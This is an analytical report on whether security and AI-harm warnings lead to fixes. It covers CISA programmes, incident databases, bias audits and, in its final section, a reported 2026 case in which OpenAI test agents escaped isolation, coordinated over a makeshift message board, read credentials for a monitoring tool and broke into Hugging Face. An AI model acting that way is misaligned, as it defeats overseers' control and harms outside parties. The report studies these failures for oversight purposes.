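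The catalogue's effect as advice is harder to judge. Bitsight's data, which cover organisations inside and outside the federal government, show a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days for other flaws, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Flaws that attackers are already using tend to be serious and well publicised, so owners would probably have fixed many of them sooner even without the catalogue, though The Record takes the gap as a sign that the catalogue works. The gap is much smaller in CISA's own comparison. Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, said that listed flaws took nine days less to fix on average, or 36 days less on machines that face the internet, according to The Record.

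Even the shorter of Bitsight's two median patching times is almost six months, and someone is known to be attacking the flaw throughout that period.

Some organisations fixed flaws faster without being required to. CISA offers organisations free scans that list the flaws in their systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, among critical infrastructure organisations in the scheme, the time taken to fix listed flaws fell over two years by 50% for the most serious and 25% for the next most serious. These organisations had volunteered, so they were probably keener than most to fix what the scans found, and there was no control group. Still, faster repairs are what theory would predict when owners who can repair their own systems learn of the flaws.

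### The 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a new order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which ExecutiveGov reports replaced both the 2021 order and an earlier one about systems that face the internet. Deadlines now depend on four questions:

- Can people reach the machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the machine?

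An agency has three days to fix a listed flaw on a publicly exposed machine if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control. It has 14 or 60 days to fix less dangerous flaws, and some can wait until the machine's next major upgrade, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Letting agencies postpone minor repairs matters as much as hurrying the urgent ones, because the same staff do both.

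In the most urgent cases, the agency must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch, because a patch closes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. Under CISA's guidance, staff should decide whether a flaw needs this check and call in the right team within two hours of its appearance in the catalogue. They should collect evidence and apply critical patches within a day, and write a report on any intrusion within three days.

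The order binds only federal agencies, but it is starting to affect their suppliers. Agencies have to review their contracts, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the order focuses too narrowly on individual flaws. He argues that, because nobody can patch everything, organisations should also remove unnecessary access rights so that an attacker who breaks into one machine can do less damage. BeyondTrust sells products for managing such rights, but his point holds for any warning system. If repairs can't keep up with warnings, limiting the harm from all unrepaired flaws at once may achieve more than issuing another list of flaws.

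### Warnings about ransomware

Since early 2023 CISA has also directly warned organisations whose internet-facing devices have flaws that ransomware gangs often use. According to SecurityWeek, each warning includes the device's make, model and internet address, how CISA found the flaw and advice on fixing it, but the recipient does not have to comply. CISA sent 1,754 of these warnings in 2023. In 852 cases (49%), the owner then patched the device, protected it another way or took it offline. Greig reports in *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot* that 641 warnings went to government bodies, including schools and universities, and 440 to healthcare organisations.

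CISA's 49% response rate is far higher than in most of the notification experiments, but CISA had no unwarned group for comparison, and some owners would have acted anyway. In the Heartbleed trial, patching in the unwarned group suggests that about two thirds of the early patching among warned operators would have happened without the email. If the same was true of CISA's warnings, they caused only about 270 of the 852 repairs. The real number could be higher, because few flaws get as much publicity as Heartbleed, or lower, because CISA's recipients may have had longer to act on their own.

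The count of 852 may be inaccurate. Emily Austin, a researcher at the security company Censys, told CIO Dive that a device can be offline during one scan and back online later, and that it was unclear how CISA handled such cases.

Many of the owners who did nothing probably couldn't easily take their systems offline. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, another security company, pointed out in the same article that pumps have to run and operating theatres have to stay open. A hospital that can install a patch only by shutting down a system its surgeons need has the authority to install it but, in practice, lacks the means. The warning would have been more useful if the owners had had spare systems to run during the repair.

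A separate CISA programme warns organisations that an attack has already begun. Security companies, intelligence agencies and internet firms tell CISA when they see criminals preparing to lock or steal an organisation's data, and CISA tries to warn the organisation before that happens. It sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. By August 2025 the total was 4,300, and CISA estimated that the warnings had saved more than $9 billion, or about $2 million each. That estimate depends on guesses about attacks that did not happen, so it is much less certain than a count of patched devices.

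One employee, David Stern, sent all the warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he resigned on 19 December 2025, after the government ordered him to move to a different agency in Boston or leave. CISA said the programme was continuing, and one source said the agency was training several replacements. Other sources said that companies had passed on tips because they trusted Stern, and that they were reconsidering how to work with CISA. The Record quotes a letter from members of Congress saying that CISA had lost nearly a third of its staff by August 2026. After Stern left, the companies could still spot attacks, but their tips could protect a victim only if somebody knew whom to call and called in time.

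### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing is CISA's largest effort by volume and has the weakest link to action. The free service, which began in 2016, lets government agencies and companies exchange machine-readable threat indicators, but participants decide for themselves how to use them. The table shows figures from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

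| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2023 and 2024 the number of indicators rose almost tenfold, while participation stayed at about a third of its peak. Most of the rise came from one company, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection. The number had collapsed in 2022 because one federal body, which had been contributing about nine million indicators, stopped. An official who tracked only the number of indicators would have seen a collapse and then a recovery, although few organisations joined or left in either year.

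Indicators were also hard to use. Participants interviewed for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) said that most indicators lacked the context decision makers needed to act. Suppose a hospital receives an internet address labeled "malicious". Blocking it might stop an attack or cut off a supplier, and the hospital can't tell which is more likely without knowing who used the address, when, and for what. The inspector general had raised the same problem in 2017 and 2020, and blamed it partly on a shortage of staff.

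Secrecy contributes to the lack of context. When an indicator comes from a classified source, analysts remove the secret parts before sharing it, and the background that would explain it may stay classified. At the time of the 2020 audit, analysts were also moving these indicators between systems by email, which delayed information that was already going out of date.

The auditors questioned 135 participants in 2025. Only ten answered, and none of the federal agencies did. Those ten said the service was useful. It costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant, although some participants pass the indicators on to their own customers. These figures don't measure how many attacks the indicators stopped. The fall in participation suggests that many organisations did not find the indicators worth the trouble, even though they were free.

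### The Target breach

Companies can also fail to act on warnings from their own software. In November and December 2013, thieves broke into the network of Target, one of the largest American retailers, and stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target's intrusion-detection software raised warnings during the attack, but the company did not act on them. Target had also relied on suppliers with weak security and had not separated its most sensitive data from the rest of its network.

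Target had the authority to act because it owned the network and could have disconnected any part of it. The failure occurred when Target's staff had to interpret the warnings or decide what to do about them. The reason is less clear, because the committee's staff worked from press reports and outside experts' analyses. They admitted that the full story might not emerge until Target finished its own investigation, according to CBS News' *Senate report details Target's missed chances to stop data breach*.

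Hindsight makes the failure look simpler than it probably was. It is now clear which warnings mattered, but a large retailer's security team sees many alerts that come to nothing, and investigators rarely count the ones it was right to ignore. The case shows that a company can detect an attack and still suffer it, but not how often this happens or whether Target's staff were careless or overwhelmed.

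### More reports than people can read

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, he describes the pressure that the volume of reports put on his team. The team began to receive reports of security flaws that AI had invented. The reports were polite and confident, but described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. Repeatedly rejecting them wore the team down, and on 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

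The reports then improved, but the team's workload did not fall. Most of the new reports describe a real bug, though often not a security flaw, and several people may report the same bug after running the same tools. The team can dismiss an absurd report in minutes, but investigating a plausible one takes hours to days.

Better detection can therefore add to the burden on the people who respond. Suppose a project's volunteers have 20 hours a week for security reports and each report takes five hours, so they can handle four a week. If six arrive each week, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 104 reports after a year, or six months' work. If a new tool doubles arrivals to twelve a week, the backlog grows four times as fast. The extra reports make users safer only if the volunteers can pick out the most dangerous ones without reading everything. Ten more hours a week would have been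 enough to handle the original six reports a week.

Few open-source projects, whose code is free for anyone to use and change, can pay for those hours. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools create more review work for maintainers while many projects lack reliable funding. Large companies can more easily hire help. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

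### The flood of flaws in 2026

Hendrix and Faler write that since Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The number of flaws made public during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 in a single monthly release. These figures show how much warnings have increased, but not how many flaws remain unfixed. A Microsoft patch protects customers only after they install it.

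AI might also write the patches. A study by the password company 1Password, discussed by a co-author in the podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), found that about half of AI-written patches fail. A 50% success rate could still save time if maintainers could quickly tell the good patches from the bad. But Stenberg says that the curl team spends most of its time working out whether a report is right, and that fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Automatic patches would therefore save little time for a project like curl.

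Patching in a hurry also carries risks. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler take them as a sign that the rush to patch is breaking things. But outages on this scale also have other causes, so their timing alone does not show that a patch caused any particular one.

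### When publication helps attackers

Unlike a warning about a drug, a public warning about a software flaw can increase the danger, because it also reaches people who would exploit the flaw. Whether publication reduces harm depends largely on how quickly owners respond.

Suppose 1,000 machines share a flaw that only a few criminals know about, and each machine has a 0.1% chance of a break-in each week. If the flaw stays secret for a year, the expected number of break-ins is 1,000 × 52 × 0.001 = 52. Suppose publishing the flaw with a patch raises the weekly risk for an unpatched machine to 1%, because many more criminals learn of it. Publication then reduces the expected number of break-ins only if owners take less than 5.2 weeks on average to patch. If they take three weeks, the number is 1,000 × 3 × 0.01 = 30. If they take 25 weeks, which is about Bitsight's median for flaws in the catalogue,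 it is 250, almost five times as many as with secrecy.

AI could move that point in either direction. If it makes attackers twice as effective once a flaw is public, publication does more harm than good unless owners patch within 2.6 weeks. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can already turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. This weakens the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready, because open-source developers often work on the patch in public. But if AI also helps criminals find flaws on their own, secrecy protects less. Tripling the weekly risk from a secret flaw in the example raises the break-even point to 15.6 weeks.

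According to the security company VulnCheck, attackers have so far used about 1% of the flaws that AI has found (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). One of its researchers said that AI was helping people to find flaws more than to exploit them. The 1% figure comes from a vendor, dates from July 2026, only three months after Mythos appeared, and leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. But if it holds, most of the new flaws are less urgent than their number suggests, and knowing which ones attackers are using matters even more.

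CISA's systems mostly avoid the problem. Attackers already know about the flaws in the catalogue, although a listing may draw the attention of others, and the ransomware warnings go only to the organisation at risk. The danger is greatest when information becomes public before owners can act on it. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), a researcher discusses work published by the security company Orca on flaws that developers have fixed in the main copy of a program but not in the versions that people actually use. Such gaps used to be very hard to find but are now very easy to find. An attacker can learn about the flaw from the public fix while users still have no new version to install.

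## Analyses of AI incident databases and public audits

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, modeled it partly on a public list used in cybersecurity that gives every known software flaw its own number. People who find their software on such a list can usually install a patch. AI incident reports don't come with one, so readers have to work out whether their own system could fail in the same way and then persuade somebody to change it.

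### How the databases work

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a public report, usually a news article. Human editors then decide whether it describes a harm, or a near miss, in which an AI system played a part. They do not define harm strictly, and a contributor needs only a plausible argument that some occurred. All reports of the same event share one incident number. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. In mid-November, the newest incident on the database's front page was number 1,828, though the total may be slightly lower if editors have merged or dropped entries.

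AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public and relies mainly on the press. It covers disputes as well as harms, and ordinary automation as well as AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes both collections as holding hundreds of incidents.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, with far less human labour. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The total rose from 14,530 in mid-2026 to about 19,565 by early December. Some entries are not events in the ordinary sense, such as a hazard dated 2 December 2026 that consists of Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI could cause human extinction.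 The software also processes only four days of news at a time, so a story that returns to the headlines a month later may become a second incident.

Researchers had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A wider definition produces a bigger database, so the three collections cannot be compared by size.

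All three miss most harms. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass through before it enters a public database. Somebody has to detect it, recognise AI as a cause, record it and report it, and then the people who run the database have to find the report and judge it to be in scope. If half of the cases that reach each filter pass it, one harm in 64 (0.5⁶) becomes an entry. If journalists then grew more interested and three quarters of cases passed the reporting filter, the number of entries would rise by half, even though the AI systems were no more harmful.

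The filters also leave out some victims more often than others. An incident database will probably include a chatbot that shocks English-speaking users but miss a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little press coverage.

### The aim of preventing repeated failures

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because nobody had collected the earlier ones. One of McGregor's models was aviation, where deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry studied its accidents in a shared database. Product managers, risk officers and engineers would search a similar database of AI incidents before launching a system. For example, a social network about to add automatic translation would find the case of a man whom police arrested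 after software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". The company could not prevent every such error, but it could label the text as a machine translation.

McGregor intended the database for readers who had the power to change their products, but it is less clear whether they do so. No published study appears to have shown that AI failures recur less often because of the database. Richards and colleagues accept that it has fallen short of its original mission, and other researchers they cite blame the news reports, which seldom contain enough technical detail for an engineer to learn what went wrong.

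Aviation has investigators who recover the wreckage and flight data, and regulators who can ground an aircraft, but the AI incident database has neither. Richards and colleagues describe a researcher who identified 24 separate sources of risk by studying the first self-driving car crash to kill a pedestrian. The researcher could do this because official investigators had already published detailed reports.

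Some evidence suggests that the database changes what people know. Students who used it in a university machine learning course came away with a better understanding of AI harms and a stronger sense of urgency about them. This is an early step toward reducing harm, but the students had no products to fix, so the result doesn't show whether greater awareness leads to fixes.

Repeated failures are easy to find in the database. Between May and July 2026, editors added at least nine court cases involving legal citations or quotations that AI had apparently invented, a failure that lawyers had been reading about for years. There might have been more such cases without the database, and many more lawyers now use AI, so the repeats don't prove that the database is useless.

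Companies may also struggle to find the entries that matter to them. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) explains that searching by a model's name returns many irrelevant failures and misses relevant ones in which a different model did the same job. The paper describes a tool, built by a company that sponsors the database, that writes a short statement of what each failed system was for and compares it with descriptions of a customer's own systems. It gives no figures on whether customers had fewer failures after using the tool. A trial could test this by sending the matches to a random half of customers, but it would need a great many companies because serious failures are rare.

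### Who finds the failures

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 incidents from the database that happened between 2020 and 2026. They started with 1,365 records and removed older cases, scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and others that had little to do with how an organisation manages a system in use. Companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawyers found the rest.

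Internal monitoring may catch far more than one failure in twenty, because failures that companies catch and fix quietly rarely reach the press. Suppose companies catch 800 of 1,000 failures themselves and outsiders find the other 200. If the press reports only 10 of the failures that companies caught and 190 of those that outsiders found, internal monitoring will account for 10 of the 200 failures in the database, or 5%, even though it caught 80% of all failures. The true share can be high, since monitors presumably caught most of the incidents in the cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues mention.

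Mumtaz and colleagues also used software to search the reports for signs that each organisation had followed European and American rules and guidelines. By this measure, the organisation fully or partly complied with the European Union's requirement to monitor high-risk AI systems after release in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. They call internal monitoring a strong indicator of better compliance and a plausible cause of it.

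The comparison is weaker than those percentages suggest. The first figure represents 21 incidents. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and failures that companies find and fix in private seldom reach the database. The scoring seems partly circular, because the software used the way an incident was detected as evidence of whether the organisation had been monitoring, so an incident found by a company's own monitor was likely to count as compliant. On a broader American framework, where monitoring is only one of several items, the gap was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%. None of these figures measures harm, and a company could comply with every rule on monitoring and still hurt as many people as before.

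The same study has a more encouraging result for detection by outsiders. In 57.5% of the incidents, the reports mentioned that somebody had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. The journalists and users who found these failures could not switch the systems off themselves, but in many cases somebody with that power did so after the story came out. The figure comes from a search for words such as "recall" and "shutdown", so it does not measure how long the systems stayed off or whether anyone repaired them.

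### Who responds

In 2023 the database's editors began tagging reports in which a developer, or an organisation using a system, publicly acknowledged an incident, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues examined the results in March 2025, when the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, but only five were official responses of the kind they had hoped for.

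Microsoft wrote one of the five after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. The maker of a security robot wrote another after the robot collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn and improve, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the responses about what the companies had learned or would do differently. The other 158 reports mostly recorded reactions from victims and politicians, or statements that reporters or regulators had extracted from a company, which often blamed somebody else. Companies may repair faults without announcing it, so there could be more repairs than the number of responses suggests.

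Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and used the system made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Most of the incidents in this last group that received responses involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and the responses came from victims, parents, schools and legislators.

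In 2023, fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. The police struggled to investigate because they could not recover any of the images. Parents organised meetings, a 14-year-old student met lawmakers in Washington, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Congress passed a different law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in 2025, and the database now includes two cases that prosecutors have brought under it. This is one of the better examples of publicity helping to create a new power to intervene. But it took an angry community, sympathetic victims and a harm that almost nobody defended, and the press spread the story, not the database.

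When companies did respond to an incident, their response seems to have depended partly on how powerful the victims were. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay insulted the public, but it opened an investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. In the few cases where a technology company harmed its own users and later responded, the response was more substantive when a regulator could use existing privacy or trade law. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative because it rests on a handful of incidents that journalists chose to cover.

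### The missing denominator

The number of entries in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and what share of the harm gets reported. Multiplying the three gives the count, but the count alone cannot reveal any of them. Suppose a company runs a fleet of delivery robots that sometimes injure pedestrians:

| Year | Deliveries | Injuries per million deliveries | Total injuries | Share reported | Database entries |
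|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 40 million | 5 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| 3 | 40 million | 8 | 320 | 10% | 32 |

In the second year, the number of entries quadruples, although total injuries only double and each delivery is twice as safe. In the third year, the robots become more dangerous and injure more people, but the number of entries falls because journalists lose interest. Someone who saw only the number of entries would wrongly conclude that the robots became more dangerous in the second year and safer in the third.

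Editors' choices also affect the count. The database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), an increase of 37%. But at least 15 of the later incidents concern Kosovo, where Atherton, the lead editor, had decided to look back through local news for incidents that foreign media had missed. Without those 15, the increase would be 23%. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

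Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the database against better records, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded up to four incidents a month and California up to 22, and the two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). When Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into phases, such as rapid growth or a stable level of harm, the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

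Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed flat while the cars drove many more miles, so the rate per million miles seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues read this as a sign that more driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data do not establish that the cars became safer.

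Most AI products have no public record of use, and researchers have to estimate it. Mengesha and colleagues did so for conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's published figures on its own users with estimates of web traffic, and assumed that people use other chatbots in the same way:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
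| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Those in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The estimates suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of harmful conversations rose by more than 1.5 million, whereas the database entries would suggest a rapidly growing danger. Engineers need the rate to know whether a safeguard works, but the total also matters because a better average does nothing for the family of somebody who has died. The estimates are rough. OpenAI measured how often its models went wrong in especially difficult conversations, so the shares are probably too high for ordinary ones, and the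 method gives only a 59% probability that use rose while the harm per conversation fell.

Readers often infer more from incident counts than the counts support. Abraham and colleagues report that a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and that four days later *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The OECD, by contrast, points out on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share accounts for how much journalists write about AI, but not for how much people use it.

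Measuring a trend well does not give anyone the power to change it. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests and several states opened investigations. A few identifiable firms ran the cars under government permits, and as Abraham and colleagues put it, "When a regulator called, someone answered." Deepfake software, by contrast, was already on thousands of people's computers, and nobody could recall it. They estimate that the deepfake problem rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. They found that incidents fell after TikTok adopted a policy on deepfakes in 2020, but not after later international declarations, and concluded that a measure has to reach somebody who controls distribution. This is plausible, though the database held so few deepfake incidents before 2023 that the effect of any one policy is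 hard to measure.

### An audit that named companies

The best evidence that publicity alone can improve AI comes from outside the incident databases. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru had no authority over the companies, but they sent them the results and then published the companies' names.

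Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, that the first audit had not covered. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
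| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, made about as many errors in 2018 as the named companies had in 2017. If the whole industry had been improving at the same speed, Amazon and Kairos should have made fewer errors by then.

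The comparison group was only two unnamed companies, and Raji and Buolamwini did not choose them at random. Nobody tested these two in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start. Some of the named companies may have been working on new versions before the researchers contacted them. The second test also reused the first test's photographs, which would favour a company that had prepared for that test, much as American polluters cut back on days when monitors take readings. Still, improvements of 18 to 30 percentage points in little more than a year are large, and publicity is the most likely explanation for at least part of them.

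Amazon disputed the second audit, arguing that guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying them. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition software for a year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. IBM left the general face-recognition business in the same week, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed gender. The audits gave campaigners evidence to cite, but the protests probably had more influence on the timing of the 2020 decisions.

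Amazon's objection had some merit, because fewer errors in guessing gender do not necessarily mean fewer people harmed. Police use a different function, which searches a collection of photographs for a match, and they can buy it from other companies. The AI Incident Database includes reports that Maryland police wrongfully arrested a woman in 2021 and that police wrongfully arrested a Florida crab fisherman in 2024, both after false or misleading matches. Detroit's police department tightened its rules on face recognition only after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The audits clearly led to better software, but it is unknown whether they prevented any arrests.

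### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to make public audits routine with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

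The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and can keep using the software unless somebody sues under a different law.

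For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, or they may not have used software that it covers. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether anything is wrong. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. They may also have stopped using the software, which would be a benefit that published audits would not show.

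For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software. They found that lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of the software until most companies considered themselves exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software makers. They also criticised the law's assumption that publishing audit results would be enough to stop bias.

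The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers, so the law did provide a way to respond to violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well it worked. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two of them. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, operators sent three quarters of the test calls to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

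Complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of harm. Rejected candidates rarely know whether software or a person made the decision, and they cannot compare their outcomes with those of other candidates. In 2026, the AI Incident Database added an allegation that the software company Eightfold secretly scored job applicants for employers. If this is true, the applicants had little chance to complain because they did not know the scores existed.

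### Why the two kinds of audit had different results

Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test and named them, whereas in New York the employer chooses the auditor and, in practice, decides whether to have an audit. The software's maker may feel little pressure, because the employer has to publish the results.

The face-recognition audits also measured a fault that almost anyone could understand and check, by comparing a photograph of a woman with the program's answer. Bias in hiring software is harder to check because no record shows which applicants deserved an interview. A low impact ratio may reflect biased software, a difference in the applicants' qualifications or an employer's unusual requirements, and a company can dispute the cause for a long time.

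Large technology companies could probably correct the fault cheaply by retraining a program on a wider range of faces and releasing it to every customer at once. The correction also improved their product. An employer that finds bias in its hiring software might have to replace the software, change what it looks for in candidates or go back to reading thousands of applications by hand. Publishing evidence of bias also exposes the employer to legal risk, while an employer that publishes nothing is unlikely to be fined, and any fine would be small.

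*Gender Shades* also drew more attention than hiring audits usually do. Newspapers around the world covered it, civil rights groups took up its findings, and developers who bought face-analysis software could switch to a competitor. Employers usually post hiring audits on a web page that few applicants visit, and someone who needs a job is unlikely to turn one down over an impact ratio. In Johnson's study of workplace safety, strong unions probably put the pressure on employers that job applicants lack the power to exert.

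Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. New York could change some of them without a new kind of audit. For example, it could require every employer that uses screening software to register it, or publish all the results in one place under the software makers' names. Setting a minimum ratio would go further, because the department could then act on a bad result as well as a missing one.

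The AI Incident Database already names companies in most of its entries, and the press pays attention to many of them, but the entries contain much less information about the fault itself. Raji and Buolamwini could retest the same companies' systems with the same photographs, but a database editor who wants to know whether a company has fixed a chatbot usually has only the original news story and no test to repeat.

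## Case reports of AI monitors whose alerts did not prevent harm

News stories in AI incident databases seldom reveal what a company's staff knew before anyone was harmed. Company reports, press investigations and lawsuits provide some of that history for three recent cases, all involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In the first, OpenAI staff saw AI agents breaking the rules about six weeks before agents broke into another company's computers. In the second, staff banned a ChatGPT user who killed eight people about eight months later. In the third, a lawsuit alleges that software flagged a teenager's messages for self-harm hundreds of times while the chatbot kept talking to him.

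### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It used fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to learn what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they worked together, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

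OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and summarised it in a blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give further details from the full report. Together they produce this sequence:

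| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network | Decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
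| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal software service | Opened a security incident and began repairs |
| 8 July | The agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board | Finished the repairs and resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Nothing, because they did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
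| 19 July | A monitor raised an alert about unusual activity | Began stopping the runs and investigating |
| 20–21 July | Investigators connected the agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face and the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that much of this took less than 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

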